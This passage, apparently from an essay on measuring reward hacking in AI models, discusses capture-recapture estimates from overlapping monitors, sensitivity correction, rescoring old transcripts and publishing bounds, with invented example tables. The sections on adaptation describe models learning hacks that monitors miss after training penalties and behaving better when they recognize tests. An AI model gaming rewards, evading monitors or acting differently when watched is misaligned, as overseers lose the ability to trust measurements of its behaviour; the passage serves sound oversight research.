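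Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, note that Quetelet once advocated a similar method for the census, then abandoned it after a critic questioned its assumptions. They also point out that the crucial assumption can't be tested with the lists alone, because it concerns people who are on none of them.

They did find a useful partial check. Local authorities knew of 94 potential victims, of whom 40 were also on other lists. The researchers hid the local authorities' total and tried to recover it from the overlaps among those 40. They repeated this with 11 datasets from several countries. The best of four methods produced 95% intervals that contained the known total about 90% of the time, a result they call highly encouraging. But the datasets were small, and people on one official list may be easier to find than people on none.

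AI developers could run the same check with more data. They could take the hacks they already know about from file comparisons and test whether the overlap between two monitors' detections gives an accurate estimate of the total. If it doesn't, they shouldn't trust the method to estimate hidden hacks.

The critics' proposal to follow the recorded count is less attractive for AI because detection changes so quickly, but developers can measure some of those changes by running old and new monitors at the same time.

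### When both monitors miss the same hacks

Two monitors usually catch the same blatant hacks and often miss the same subtle ones, especially if both are language models with similar training. In this invented example, each monitor catches 80% of blatant hacks and 10% of subtle ones.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant hacks | 200 | 100 |
| Subtle hacks | 200 | 300 |
| True total | 400 | 400 |
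| Found by each monitor | 180 | 110 |
| Found by both | 130 | 67 |
| Estimated total | 249 | 181 |

The estimate is too low because blatant hacks make up nearly all of the overlap. The large overlap makes both monitors look thorough, although they miss most of the subtle hacks. In year 1, they miss 170 hacks between them, but the estimate is only 19. The estimated total also falls by 27% because a larger share of the hacks are subtle, even though the true total hasn't changed.

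Binette and Steorts prove that this kind of variation can only lower a two-list estimate, if a case that is easy to catch on one list is equally easy to catch on the other. In one of their examples, the two lists together contain 20% of all cases, and the estimate is only five-ninths of the true total. A two-monitor estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, provided people have confirmed the hacks and matched them correctly. With three or more lists, the estimate can be too high or too low.

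Estimates improve a great deal when the lists work in different ways. In Theodoro's main experiment, the software that recorded an agent's actions kept failing and restarting, which left gaps in the logs. Theodoro combined these logs with a record of what had changed by the end of the session, and the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Without the record of changes, it did so in only 10 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and counting all of those as failures lowers the success rate to 90%.

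A developer could similarly pair a monitor that reads the transcript with a program that compares files before and after the session. But the method can fail without warning. When Theodoro simulated logs that lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the intervals contained the true total only 19% of the time but were barely wider than before.

Theodoro also cites an attempt to count labeling errors from the overlap between language-model judges. The intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count. For now, capture-recapture is probably more useful for showing that monitors are missing hacks than for measuring a trend.

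### When the thing being measured adapts

METR warned that training a model against a monitor may teach it hacks that the monitor misses. The monitor's sensitivity would then fall even though the monitor itself hadn't changed. A drug, by contrast, doesn't change when regulators get better at detecting its side effects.

Suppose the developer in the first invented example keeps the year 2 monitor for a third year. Models still hack in 5% of sessions, but the hacks have become subtler, and the monitor now catches 50% of them instead of 80%. The flagged rate falls from 4.95% to 3.45%. An analyst who still uses 80% in the Rogan-Gladen formula gets a corrected rate of 3.1%, so hacking seems to have fallen by 38% even though the true rate hasn't changed.

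*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports an extreme case, using monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. The researchers penalized the model during training for what a monitor detected, then fed 553 labeled responses through the trained model. In all 12 combinations of monitor and training run, the monitor used in training no longer flagged any of the responses, even though their text had not changed. Because the responses were written earlier, this test doesn't measure how well the monitors would detect the trained model's own hacks.

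*hacktrace* (2026) also describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. It kept detecting shortcuts in the trained model's own work after researchers used it as a penalty, while a simpler detector that looked at the wording became unreliable. So models don't always adapt to evade a monitor, but a monitor's old test results are poor evidence that it still works.

Sensitivity could also fall without any penalty, because more capable models may find shortcuts that are harder to recognize. AISI expects its mix of manual review and monitors may become less effective as models improve. A newer model may also recognize the tests that researchers use to collect known hacks, and behave better in them than in ordinary use. The monitor's sensitivity would then be measured on a few unusual hacks.

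### Measuring each generation afresh

Developers should therefore measure a monitor's sensitivity again for each new model, using that model's own hacks. Fiedler recommends reporting a judge's accuracy separately for every model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the figures differ between models. As models improve, collecting enough known hacks takes more runs, although using impossible tasks can reduce the number of runs needed.

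Developers should also keep at least one monitor out of training. If they penalize hacks with one monitor and measure them with another, the measurement is less likely to lose its value. This protection is only partial, because a model that learns to avoid one monitor may also become harder for similar monitors to catch.

Rescoring stored transcripts whenever the monitor improves can correct earlier results. The invented figures below show the share of sessions with a confirmed hack.

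| | First monitor | Second monitor | Third monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Model 2 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Model 3 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.9% |

A developer that never replaced its first monitor would report that hacking had halved. One that used each new monitor only on the newest model would report rates of 2.0%, 2.4% and 2.9%, a rise of 45%. Running the third monitor on every model gives a rise of 32%, the best estimate of the three.

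The table also shows signs of adaptation. The first monitor finds 91% of the hacks that the third finds in Model 1, but only 34% of those it finds in Model 3, so the newer model's hacks must be different or harder to recognize. The figure for Model 3 is the least certain because no later monitor has checked it. If a fourth monitor finds many more hacks in Model 3 but not in the others, the true rise was larger than 32%.

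### Publishing bounds

When the monitor's sensitivity is poorly known, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single corrected rate. The lower bound is the share of randomly sampled transcripts with a confirmed hack, which is what AISI's figures are meant to be. This bound requires no assumption about what the monitor missed. The analyst calculates the upper bound by dividing that share by the lowest sensitivity she considers plausible.

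Bounds can sometimes establish a trend. Suppose people confirm hacks in 2.5% of sessions one year and 6% the next, and the monitor catches at least half of all hacks in each year. The true rate was then between 2.5% and 5% in the first year and between 6% and 12% in the second, so it rose by at least a fifth, ignoring sampling error. If the second figure were 4%, the ranges would overlap, and the data couldn't show whether hacking had increased.

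The upper bound depends on an assumption that a test on well-known hacks can't justify for subtle ones. Expert review of unflagged transcripts can provide better support. If experts read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find no hacks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts contain a hack they would have recognized.
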